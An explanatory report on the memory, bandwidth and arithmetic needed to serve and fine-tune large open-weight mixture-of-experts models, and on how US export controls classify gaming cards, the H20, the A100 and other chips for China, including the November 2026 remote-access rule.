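# Fine-tuning and serving open AI models on gaming GPUs, export-compliant chips, Chinese accelerators and A100-generation cards

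## What fine-tuning and serving an open model require of a chip

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can download. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can serve the model (run it to answer requests) or fine-tune it (train it further on new material). The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, above all to China, but chip controls cannot stop people from downloading a model. How far the controls limit the use of open models therefore depends on how much hardware serving and fine-tuning need.

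An accelerator is a chip built or used for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks, most often a graphics processor (GPU). Four of its properties matter for fine-tuning and serving a model: how much memory it has, how many bytes per second it can read from that memory (its memory bandwidth), how much arithmetic it does per second, and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on text generation, models speed using the same four properties.

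Most published measurements on chips that the export controls miss or permit use DeepSeek-R1 or its close relative DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it and build on it, but did not release the training data, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). R1 is almost two years old, and much stronger open models now exist. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Neither estimate includes models that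 laboratories keep private.

### Mixtures of experts

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes in one step. It inherits this mixture-of-experts (MoE) design from DeepSeek-V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. Most layers of an MoE model contain many small blocks, called experts, instead of one large block. In DeepSeek-V3, each of these layers has 256 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. A small router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks the top eight, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The other 248 do nothing for that token but must stay in memory, because the router will probably pick a different eight for the next one.

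An MoE model's total parameters determine how much memory it fills, and its active parameters, 37 billion for R1, determine how much reading and arithmetic each token requires. An older "dense" model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. R1 is larger but needs roughly a tenth of the work per token, which is why modest chips are an option.

### Number formats and the size of the weights

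The memory that the weights fill follows from a multiplication:

weight memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Models are usually trained in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format that takes two bytes per parameter, so R1 fills 1,342 GB. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that takes one byte per parameter and would reduce R1 to 671 GB. INT8 also takes one byte, but it stores evenly spaced whole numbers and uses a scale factor to fit them to the right range. A 4-bit format halves the memory again to about 336 GB, plus a little more for the scale factor that each small group of parameters needs. With scale factors included, the common 4-bit format MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per parameter, or 356 GB for R1.

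Quantization stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, and how much worse this makes the model depends on which parameters are quantized. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) tested 4-bit formats on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an MoE model with 125 billion parameters. Quantizing every matrix worsened the paper's measure of quality by around 10 per cent, while quantizing only the routed experts, which hold 96 per cent of the parameters, worsened it by at most 0.4 per cent. Nearly all the damage came from a few dense matrices that take up little memory, so it makes sense to leave those unquantized. A public 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 does this, keeping attention and the shared experts at 16 bits. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used that version and a 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 to fit the models into the GPU memory available for its experiments.

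A chip can store numbers in one format and multiply them in another. For example, it can keep weights at 4 bits and expand them to 16 just before use, which saves memory and reading time on any hardware but does not reduce the arithmetic. To do the arithmetic faster as well, the chip needs circuits for the smaller format. Some chips have FP8 units, while others have only INT8. Software seems able to make up for most of this difference. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* gives a method for running MXFP4 models on INT8 circuits, and Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that R1 in INT8 on Huawei's chips was about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service across 16 benchmarks.

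### Prefill, decode and the speed for one user

A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, stress that the two stages load a chip very differently. Prefill reads a weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs. Decode for a single user applies each weight it reads to only one token.

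A standard formula, the roofline, makes this exact. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

where arithmetic intensity is the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads. Take an imaginary accelerator that does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 4,000 GB per second. It needs 250 operations per byte to keep its circuits busy. Decode for one user offers two, a multiplication and an addition for each one-byte weight. More than 99 per cent of the arithmetic power then stands idle, and a chip with a tenth of it would write just as fast.

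What remains is a ceiling that memory alone sets:

single-stream decode ceiling = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters read per token

R1 at 8 bits reads 37 GB per token, so every 1,000 GB per second of bandwidth allows at most 27 tokens per second. At 4 bits it reads 18.5 GB per token, and the limit rises to 54. Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits would generate two or three tokens per second with the same bandwidth.

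This number depends heavily on the kind of memory. Data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips packed next to the processor, while ordinary computers use DDR modules, which plug into the main board. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, a stack of the newest HBM holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB per second, while a DDR5 module holds 64 GB and delivers 51 GB per second. Twelve DDR5 modules, each with its own channel to the processor, hold 768 GB, enough for R1 at 8 bits. Together they deliver 612 GB per second, for a ceiling of 16 or 17 tokens per second. Sixteen HBM stacks hold the same amount but deliver about 26,000 GB per second, for a ceiling of about 700 tokens per second.

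This explains why specialists can disagree about whether MoE helps. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, count it among the trends that make serving harder, because it increases the memory needed and the traffic between chips. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) count it as an advantage for people who run models at home or in their own offices. Both seem right about their own customers. MoE needs less memory bandwidth but more capacity, which suits an operator who buys all memory as HBM poorly but suits somebody with a board full of ordinary modules very well, even after the surge in memory prices in 2026.

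Real speeds usually fall below the ceiling, though predicting extra tokens can raise them above it. DeepSeek-V3 has a small extra module that predicts the token after next, and the main model checks that prediction in its next pass. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of the predictions are accepted, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. The gain should be smaller for a single user of an MoE model, because two tokens mostly use different experts and the chip has to read both sets.

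Splitting a model over several chips can also raise the ceiling, but only if the chips read from memory at the same time. Their bandwidths add up when each chip holds a share of every layer. If each chip instead holds consecutive complete layers and passes its result to the next, a single user gets the bandwidth of only one chip at a time.

Prefill speed depends on arithmetic rather than bandwidth, except at extreme prompt lengths. Prefill takes about two operations per active parameter per token, or 74 billion per token for R1. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, the length of a book or a moderate software project, therefore takes 7.4 quadrillion operations, not counting attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations per second needs 74 seconds to do this before the first word of the answer appears. A chip with high bandwidth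 but little arithmetic capacity will therefore start its answer late and then generate text quickly. This difference matters for export controls because the main US measure of a chip, total processing performance (TPP), is based on arithmetic.

### Many users at once

Serving one person at a time wastes much of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Batching reduces this waste by reading each weight once and applying it to the current token of many conversations. As the batch grows, decode speed is limited less by bandwidth and more by arithmetic. *SPAD* (2025) traces this shift in simulations. The imaginary accelerator above would need to apply each weight to 125 tokens to reach its 250 operations per byte.

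For a dense model, that means 125 simultaneous conversations, but an MoE model needs far more. R1 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, so each expert receives on average one token for every 32 in the batch, and 125 tokens per expert take 4,000 conversations. With 32 conversations, if every expert is equally likely to be chosen, the chips read nearly two thirds of the experts at every step, and most of those process only one or two tokens. An open MoE model is therefore cheap to run for one person on slow memory and cheap per token for many users on a large installation, but a group of thirty benefits much less from sharing.

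Each conversation also needs its own memory. To avoid recomputing the whole text at each step, the model stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far in the KV cache (for "key" and "value", the two kinds of stored vector). The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Users share the model's weights but not the cache, so each decode step has to read every user's cache separately. For this reason, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* holds that attention during decode stays limited by bandwidth at any batch size.

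DeepSeek designed its models to keep this cache small by compressing keys and values into one short vector. Zhao and colleagues put it at 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 4,096 tokens then takes 0.29 GB, which is negligible for one user. For 4,000 users, the total is about 1,150 GB, well over the 671 GB that the weights take at 8 bits, and with Llama's cache it would be more than 8,000 GB. *FengHuang* (2025) notes that serving systems such as SGLang reserve most of the memory for the cache rather than the weights. Long texts also enlarge the cache. A single conversation of 128,000 tokens with R1 has a cache of 9 GB, which, with 4-bit weights, increases the amount of data the chip reads for every token by half.

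An installation of this size has many chips, which must exchange data. Expert parallelism, the arrangement that suits MoE models best, places a few experts on each accelerator and sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts and back again. Zhao and colleagues calculate how long this takes with one expert per device and 32 tokens on each device. In every layer, a device sends those tokens to nine experts and collects the results, a total of about 6 MB. A 400-gigabit InfiniBand connection, a standard data-centre network link, carries 50 GB per second and takes 121 microseconds to transfer that much. DeepSeek alternates between two half-batches to hide the delay, which doubles the time per layer, so 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. This limits each user to 67 tokens per second, however fast the chips are. With the 900 GB per second links inside Nvidia's GB200 rack systems, the limit rises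 to about 1,200.

Both numbers are theoretical, and the second assumes the chips are fast enough to keep up. But 67 tokens per second is a comfortable speed for a reader, so slow links need not rule out a service. Designers can also work around slow links. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 whose chip-to-chip links Nvidia had cut from 900 to 400 GB per second to satisfy US rules. DeepSeek avoided splitting each matrix between chips, the method that needs the most traffic, and restricted each token to experts on at most four machines.

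### Fine-tuning

Training a model on new text costs about three times as much arithmetic per token as reading it:

fine-tuning arithmetic ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations belong to the forward pass, the same computation as in prefill. Two more carry the error back to earlier layers, and the last two calculate how each weight should change. The formula gives 222 billion operations per token for R1. Zhao and colleagues state 250 billion for V3 with texts of 4,096 tokens. The difference is probably due to attention, which the formula ignores.

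These quantities are small by the standards of the field. A collection of 10,000 examples with 1,000 tokens each contains 10 million tokens, and one pass through it takes R1 2.2 quintillion operations. Hardware that sustains 100 trillion operations per second finishes in a little over six hours. Memory is the harder problem, because full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight and keeps several numbers for each one. *ZeRO* (2019) established the customary count for the Adam optimizer, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises it: 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which it should change), 4 for a more precise master copy and 8 for the optimizer's running averages. At 16 bytes per parameter, R1 takes 10.7 TB, or 135 accelerators with 80 GB each, not counting memory for the text being processed.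 This total includes the inactive experts, since training updates them too.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. *LoRA* (2021) proposed freezing the model, adding the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, and training only those two. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains nearly 17 million numbers. At a rank of 16, the two added matrices measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 and together contain 131,000 numbers, or 0.78 per cent as many. (*LoRAFusion* (2025) gives half that percentage for the same example, apparently counting only one of the two matrices.) Only the added numbers need gradients and optimizer state. The frozen weights need 2 bytes each in BF16 instead of 16, which cuts memory almost eightfold. R1 then needs 1,342 GB, plus perhaps 100 GB if every expert gets an adapter, or far less if only the attention layers do. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers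 Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* reports figures close to this estimate for LoRA on the 671-billion-parameter V3, with 1.2 to 1.3 TB of ordinary memory and about 70 GB of GPU memory. Holding the frozen weights at 4 bits would bring the total under 500 GB.

LoRA also reduces the arithmetic, though by much less. Frozen weights need no gradients of their own, which removes two of the six operations, so fine-tuning R1 takes about 148 billion operations per token. The six-hour job then takes a little over four hours.

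The original LoRA paper found that the method matched or beat full fine-tuning on four models, the largest of which was GPT-3. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, the company Thinking Machines Lab more recently found that LoRA, if configured correctly, can match full fine-tuning with about 67 per cent of the compute. But LoRA falls further behind full fine-tuning when training batches are large. There is little reason to use full fine-tuning to teach a model a style, a specialist subject or a company's procedures.

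Making a model substantially more capable can take much more compute. The amount used in post-training, which is all training after the first long run, varies widely. V3's took 5,000 of its 2.8 million GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 and its experimental forerunner R1-Zero ran on 512 H800s for about 80 and 198 hours, or some 142,000 GPU-hours in total. They needed more because of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Writing the attempts is decode, which needs bandwidth, and training on them needs arithmetic, so a chip that is weak in either slows the whole run.

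### How a larger model changes the figures

The frontier-class open models of 2026, those among the strongest that anyone can download, are bigger than R1. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters. The company's product site, Kimi, describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, with 16 of 896 experts used for each token.

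| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 104 billion |
| Weights in BF16 | 1.34 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.34 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Read per token at 4 bits | 18.5 GB | 52 GB |
| Decode ceiling per 1,000 GB/s, at 4 bits | 54 tokens/s | 19 tokens/s |
| Memory for full-parameter fine-tuning | 10.7 TB | 44.8 TB |
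| Fine-tuning arithmetic per token | 222 billion | 624 billion |

At equal precision, Kimi K3 takes up a little over four times as much memory as R1. That ratio somewhat overstates the practical difference, because the models' native formats differ. DeepSeek trained R1 for 8 bits, while Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the start. Kimi K3's released files total about 1.56 TB, 2.3 times R1's 671 GB. Smaller formats have offset a good part of the growth in model size, but they can hardly do so again on the same scale, since few bits remain to cut. Measurements on R1 are therefore a fair guide to how a chip behaves, but they understate how many chips a current model needs.

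### Four tests of sufficiency

Whether a chip is sufficient depends on its use. Here, "sufficient" means passing four tests, which apply to a whole machine or cluster as much as to a single chip.

A model fits only if memory can hold its weights, the KV cache and some working space. Models often narrowly fail to fit. For example, eight 80 GB accelerators have 640 GB in total, which is just too little for R1 at 8 bits but ample at 4 bits.

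Zhao and colleagues consider about 20 tokens per second more than enough for personal use, and Zuo and colleagues base their main commercial target on the same rate, one token every 50 milliseconds. That rate suits a person who reads along, but it suits reasoning models less well because they write long drafts before they answer. At 20 tokens per second, a draft of 10,000 tokens takes over eight minutes, in addition to the wait during prefill.

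To serve many users, a chip must keep the cost per token bearable. That cost is the machine's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. A machine that costs 16 dollars an hour and generates 20 tokens per second for one customer produces a million tokens for 222 dollars. If batching raises the total to 2,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost 2.22 dollars. Hardware that is fast enough for one user can therefore be a hundred times too expensive for serving many, and the price must also compete with what others charge for the same open model.

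Fine-tuning R1 may be feasible with LoRA, which needs roughly 0.4 to 1.4 TB of memory, but not with full-parameter training, which needs 10.7 TB. Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1 requires hundreds of accelerators for days or weeks, and software that stays stable throughout.

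## What the US chip rules cover and what they leave out

How fast a chip generates text for one user depends on its memory bandwidth, but US export law classifies chips mainly by how fast they do arithmetic. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, sorts goods by export control classification number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards containing them fall under 4A090. The suffix ".z" marks products, such as encryption equipment, that an older number already covered and that also meet the limits for advanced chips. Most chips below those limits can go to China without a licence, unless BIS restricts the particular buyer or use.

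### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, with a formula that also appears in the US tariff text reproduced by GOMSA (2026):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, hence the factor of 2. Nvidia's data sheets already count the two separately, so TPP for its chips is the advertised speed for ordinary "dense" matrices, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the operations in bits. The most prominent number on a data sheet is often twice the dense speed because it is for "sparse" matrices, in which half the entries are zero.

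Nvidia's H100, for example, performs 989.5 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulate steps per second, each counted as two operations, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it runs half as fast, but the numbers are twice as long, so its TPP is the same. The A100, Nvidia's data-centre chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,992. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, or 15 per cent of the H100's. The H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, but the formula doesn't include memory speed.

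A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around, since a buyer could combine many small chips that each stay below it. BIS therefore also uses performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only area made with modern, non-planar transistors counts. The strictest class, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) sets out. It also takes in chips with a TPP of just 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92. A milder class, 3A090.b, covers a band below that. How the classes apply to China depends on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres:

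| Designed or marketed for | Limits | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | Licence |
| Data centres (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS may be enough |
| Other uses (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more | Advance notice to BIS may be enough |
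| Other uses | TPP under 4,800 | No licence under 3A090 |

The H20 falls just below these limits, so neither half of the milder class covers it, although Nvidia sells it for data centres. Its TPP is 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2.

The "advance notice" in the table is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). According to the November 2024 version of BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, an exporter must notify the agency at least 25 days before the first shipment. The notice gives the chip's TPP and density and includes a data sheet showing how the company markets it. BIS then either confirms the exception or requires a licence application. The exception does not apply if another rule already requires a licence because of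 the buyer or the use, for example if the buyer is on the Entity List, the US list of restricted companies.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, so it is one of the non-data-centre chips that could qualify for NAC. Nvidia instead sold China a slower version, the RTX 4090 D. In the next generation, the RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,704 and its Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, about 4,750. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the 5090 D with a V2 that has the same arithmetic speed but 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB and a quarter less bandwidth.

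The RTX 5090 D's classification also depends on how Nvidia markets it. Its chip measures about 750 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.3. If Nvidia marketed the card for data centres, it would fall into the strictest class and need a licence. As a gaming card it needs none, and its classification stays the same even if a buyer later puts a thousand of them into a data centre.

### From chip-to-chip links to memory bandwidth

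BIS has changed what it measures several times, usually after Nvidia designed a chip to fit the existing limits. The first of these rules, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022), covered chips that both reached 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800.

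A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old limits with the present ones. Link speed no longer mattered, so the A800 and H800 now needed a licence, and BIS said it would presume denial for applications to ship such chips to China. The agency also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China need a licence wherever they operate. BIS reminded exporters of this in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

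The 2023 limits still did not cover memory, which allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 there, or any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed the letter in a securities filing that month and expected the decision to cost it up to 5.5 billion dollars in unsold stock and purchase commitments. By August the government had begun to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Neither the H20's TPP nor the limits in 3A090 changed during this time, so the published thresholds alone do not show that the chip needs a licence.

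In January 2026, BIS dropped its presumption of denial for applications to export chips to China with a TPP under 21,000 and total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second. It now decides these applications case by case, and it named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples (BIS, 2026). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, and 4,800 GB per second of memory bandwidth. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, which had itself needed a licence since April 2025.

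The conditions are strict. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists certification that US customers have enough supply, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on the customer and on remote access. The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in most other countries. On paper, Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Singapore.

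A tariff seems to have been written to cover the same two chips, the H200 and the MI325X, since hardly any other product would fall within its limits. The text that GOMSA reproduces applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB per second, which includes the H200. It also applies to chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB per second, which includes the MI325X, with its TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second.

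### China's restrictions on buying Nvidia chips

A US licence does not guarantee a sale, because Chinese authorities also discourage or forbid purchases. In July 2025, soon after Washington said it would license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip contained a backdoor. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

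Chinese authorities also resisted imports of the H200. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not allowed in. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. Most of these instructions were disclosed by unnamed sources, so their exact scope is hard to establish. They suggest that China is rationing these chips rather than banning them completely, with the strictest limits on state-funded projects and some exceptions for private companies that can show a need.

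In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would stop selling the H200 in China. The H200 was the strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could hope to buy legally, so its loss makes computing power rented abroad and weaker chips at home more important to them. The decision leaves the January rule in place, and AMD could still apply under that rule to sell the MI325X.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

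Renting chips through the cloud had long been legal. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power this way was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could not import an H100, but it could use thousands of H100s over the internet if they were in Malaysia and someone else owned them.

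BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, narrows this opening. Its new § 744.24 requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that gives companies based in China "significant" computing power. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in China, and companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. Recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, are exempt.

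"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Division by the TPP of each chip shows how many a data centre can offer to Chinese customers before it needs a licence:

| Chip | TPP | Largest number within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,789 |
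| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,270 |

For comparison, the 512 H800s that DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning add up to about 8.1 million TPP.

An operator cannot avoid the limit simply by splitting a cluster between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Sites without such links count separately. This rule matters more for training than for serving an open model, because training needs many chips in constant contact, while each serving site can hold its own copy of the weights and answer its own users.

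The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts with American customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese ones, the change of use requires a licence. Operators that were already above the limit before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or, under the rule, "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of the agency's assertions about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, so the treatment of existing contracts may well lead to litigation.

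BIS now also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries that the 2023 rule did not cover: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in these countries if BIS receives the required reports. This licence requirement depends on where the chip goes, whereas § 744.24 applies worldwide and depends on who uses the chip.

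### Do chips outside the listed classes count?

The new section covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090 and the related ".z" products, but not separate high-bandwidth memory, which is listed in 3A090.c. It covers the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, because even a gaming card falls under 3A090 once its TPP reaches 4,800, but not the H20 or the RTX 5090 D. A data centre in Malaysia with only H20s could therefore rent any number of them to a Chinese company without a licence under § 744.24.

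Mixed data centres are harder to judge. Suppose an operator rents 700 H100s and 1,000 H20s to Chinese customers. The H100s have about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit, but adding the H20s would bring the total to 13.5 million, which is above it. The operator needs a licence for the H100s if every chip counts, but not if only the listed classes do.

The second reading seems more likely to me than the first on the wording, though not by much.

 

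Counting only chips in the listed classes fits BIS's stated aim of limiting remote access to "significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a presidential order has substituted for AI.) It also fits the August 2026 instructions for licence applications, reproduced by CustomsMobile, under which exporters add up the TPP of the chips in each product they ship. But the rule also contains the phrase "significant volume of computing power", and an H20 certainly supplies computing power. A cautious operator would include every chip until BIS settles the point.

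### The control on model weights

The November rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. The repeal removes ECCN 4E091, which the Diffusion Rule had created to classify AI model weights, so the regulations no longer have an entry for weights.

This changes little for open models, because 4E091 never applied to them. It covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 would have been exempt on both grounds. Its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A US licence requirement also could not easily have kept Chinese companies from using models that other Chinese companies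 publish.

### The legal status of each chip

The hardware in the following table escapes the US chip controls for different reasons, and what the US government could do about it also varies by type.

| Chip | Classification | Status for China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | TPP 2,368; below the limits of 3A090 | Licence required since April 2025 because of a letter to Nvidia; BIS has granted some |
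| RTX 4090 | TPP about 5,285; gaming card in 3A090.a | Controlled, but may qualify for NAC; many already in China |
| RTX 5090 | TPP about 6,704; gaming card in 3A090.a | Controlled, but may qualify for NAC |
| RTX 5090 D and D V2 | TPP about 4,750; gaming cards outside 3A090 | No licence under 3A090 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Workstation card; outside 3A090 if its TPP is under 4,800 and Nvidia does not design or market it for data centres | No licence under 3A090 if it meets both conditions |
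| A100 | TPP 4,992; data-centre chip in 3A090.a | Licence required since 2022; many already in China |
| Ascend 910C | TPP about 12,000; Huawei's own data-centre chip | Huawei sells it inside China, so there is no US export to license |

The limits in 3A090 have never applied to the RTX 5090 D. To restrict it, BIS would have to lower the TPP limit for gaming cards, stop distinguishing between gaming and data-centre chips, or send Nvidia another letter. Any of these would affect future sales but not the cards that Chinese buyers already own.

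Sales of the H20 and H200 to China depend on permission that the US government can withdraw at short notice, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. A Chinese company that builds a service on licensed chips therefore risks being unable to expand it, although the chips it already has will keep working.

The A100 is six years old and Nvidia has since released several faster generations, but US export controls still cover it. The limit of 4,800 does not rise as chips improve, and the A100 exceeds it by 4 per cent. Its performance is low enough to fall within the range that BIS has reviewed case by case since January 2026, so an exporter who met the other conditions could apply for a licence. The A100 is available in China mainly because Nvidia sold it there freely until 2022. The licence requirement also covers transfers within China, so a Chinese company that resells a used A100 to another can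 break US rules. BIS has little means of detecting or stopping such a sale. Much the same is true of RTX 4090s that reached China before the 2023 rule.

US rules only partly cover Huawei's Ascend 910C. No American company exports it, and BIS cannot stop Huawei from selling it in China. But the rules restrict Huawei's access to the factories, manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory it needs. The November rule tightens these restrictions further by leaving chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show a foreign factory that their product is not an advanced data-centre chip. In May 2025, BIS also warned companies that using Ascend chips could break US law, because Huawei had probably developed or produced them with American technology and without the necessary licence. This warning can deter a cloud company in Europe or the Gulf, but it matters much less to a Chinese one,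 which is limited mainly by how many Ascend chips Huawei can make.

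## The Nvidia H20: little arithmetic, much memory bandwidth

Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to 15 per cent of the H100's to keep the chip just below the US export limits of October 2023. But the H20 has larger and faster memory than the standard H100, and its links to other chips run at full speed, unlike the H800's.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 296 | 1,979 |
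| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 148 | 989 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Links between chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| 8-bit operations per byte needed to keep the circuits busy | 74 | 590 |

### Which stage each chip should win

The last row comes from Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, an analysis of DeepSeek-style models on H20s by an engineer at a Chinese insurance company. It is peak arithmetic divided by memory bandwidth. If I is the number of operations per byte, the roofline formula gives, in trillions of operations per second:

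H20 speed = min(296, 4.0 × I)

H100 speed = min(1,979, 3.35 × I)

When I, the number of operations per byte, is low, the H20 is 19 per cent faster than the H100 because its memory bandwidth is 19 per cent higher. The H20 reaches its maximum speed at 74 operations per byte. The H100 matches that speed at 88 and is 6.7 times as fast from 590 upwards. Decode for one user of an 8-bit model performs about two operations per byte, while Liu puts prefill at around a thousand. The H20 should therefore generate text for a single user about a fifth faster than the H100 but take almost seven times as long to process long prompts.

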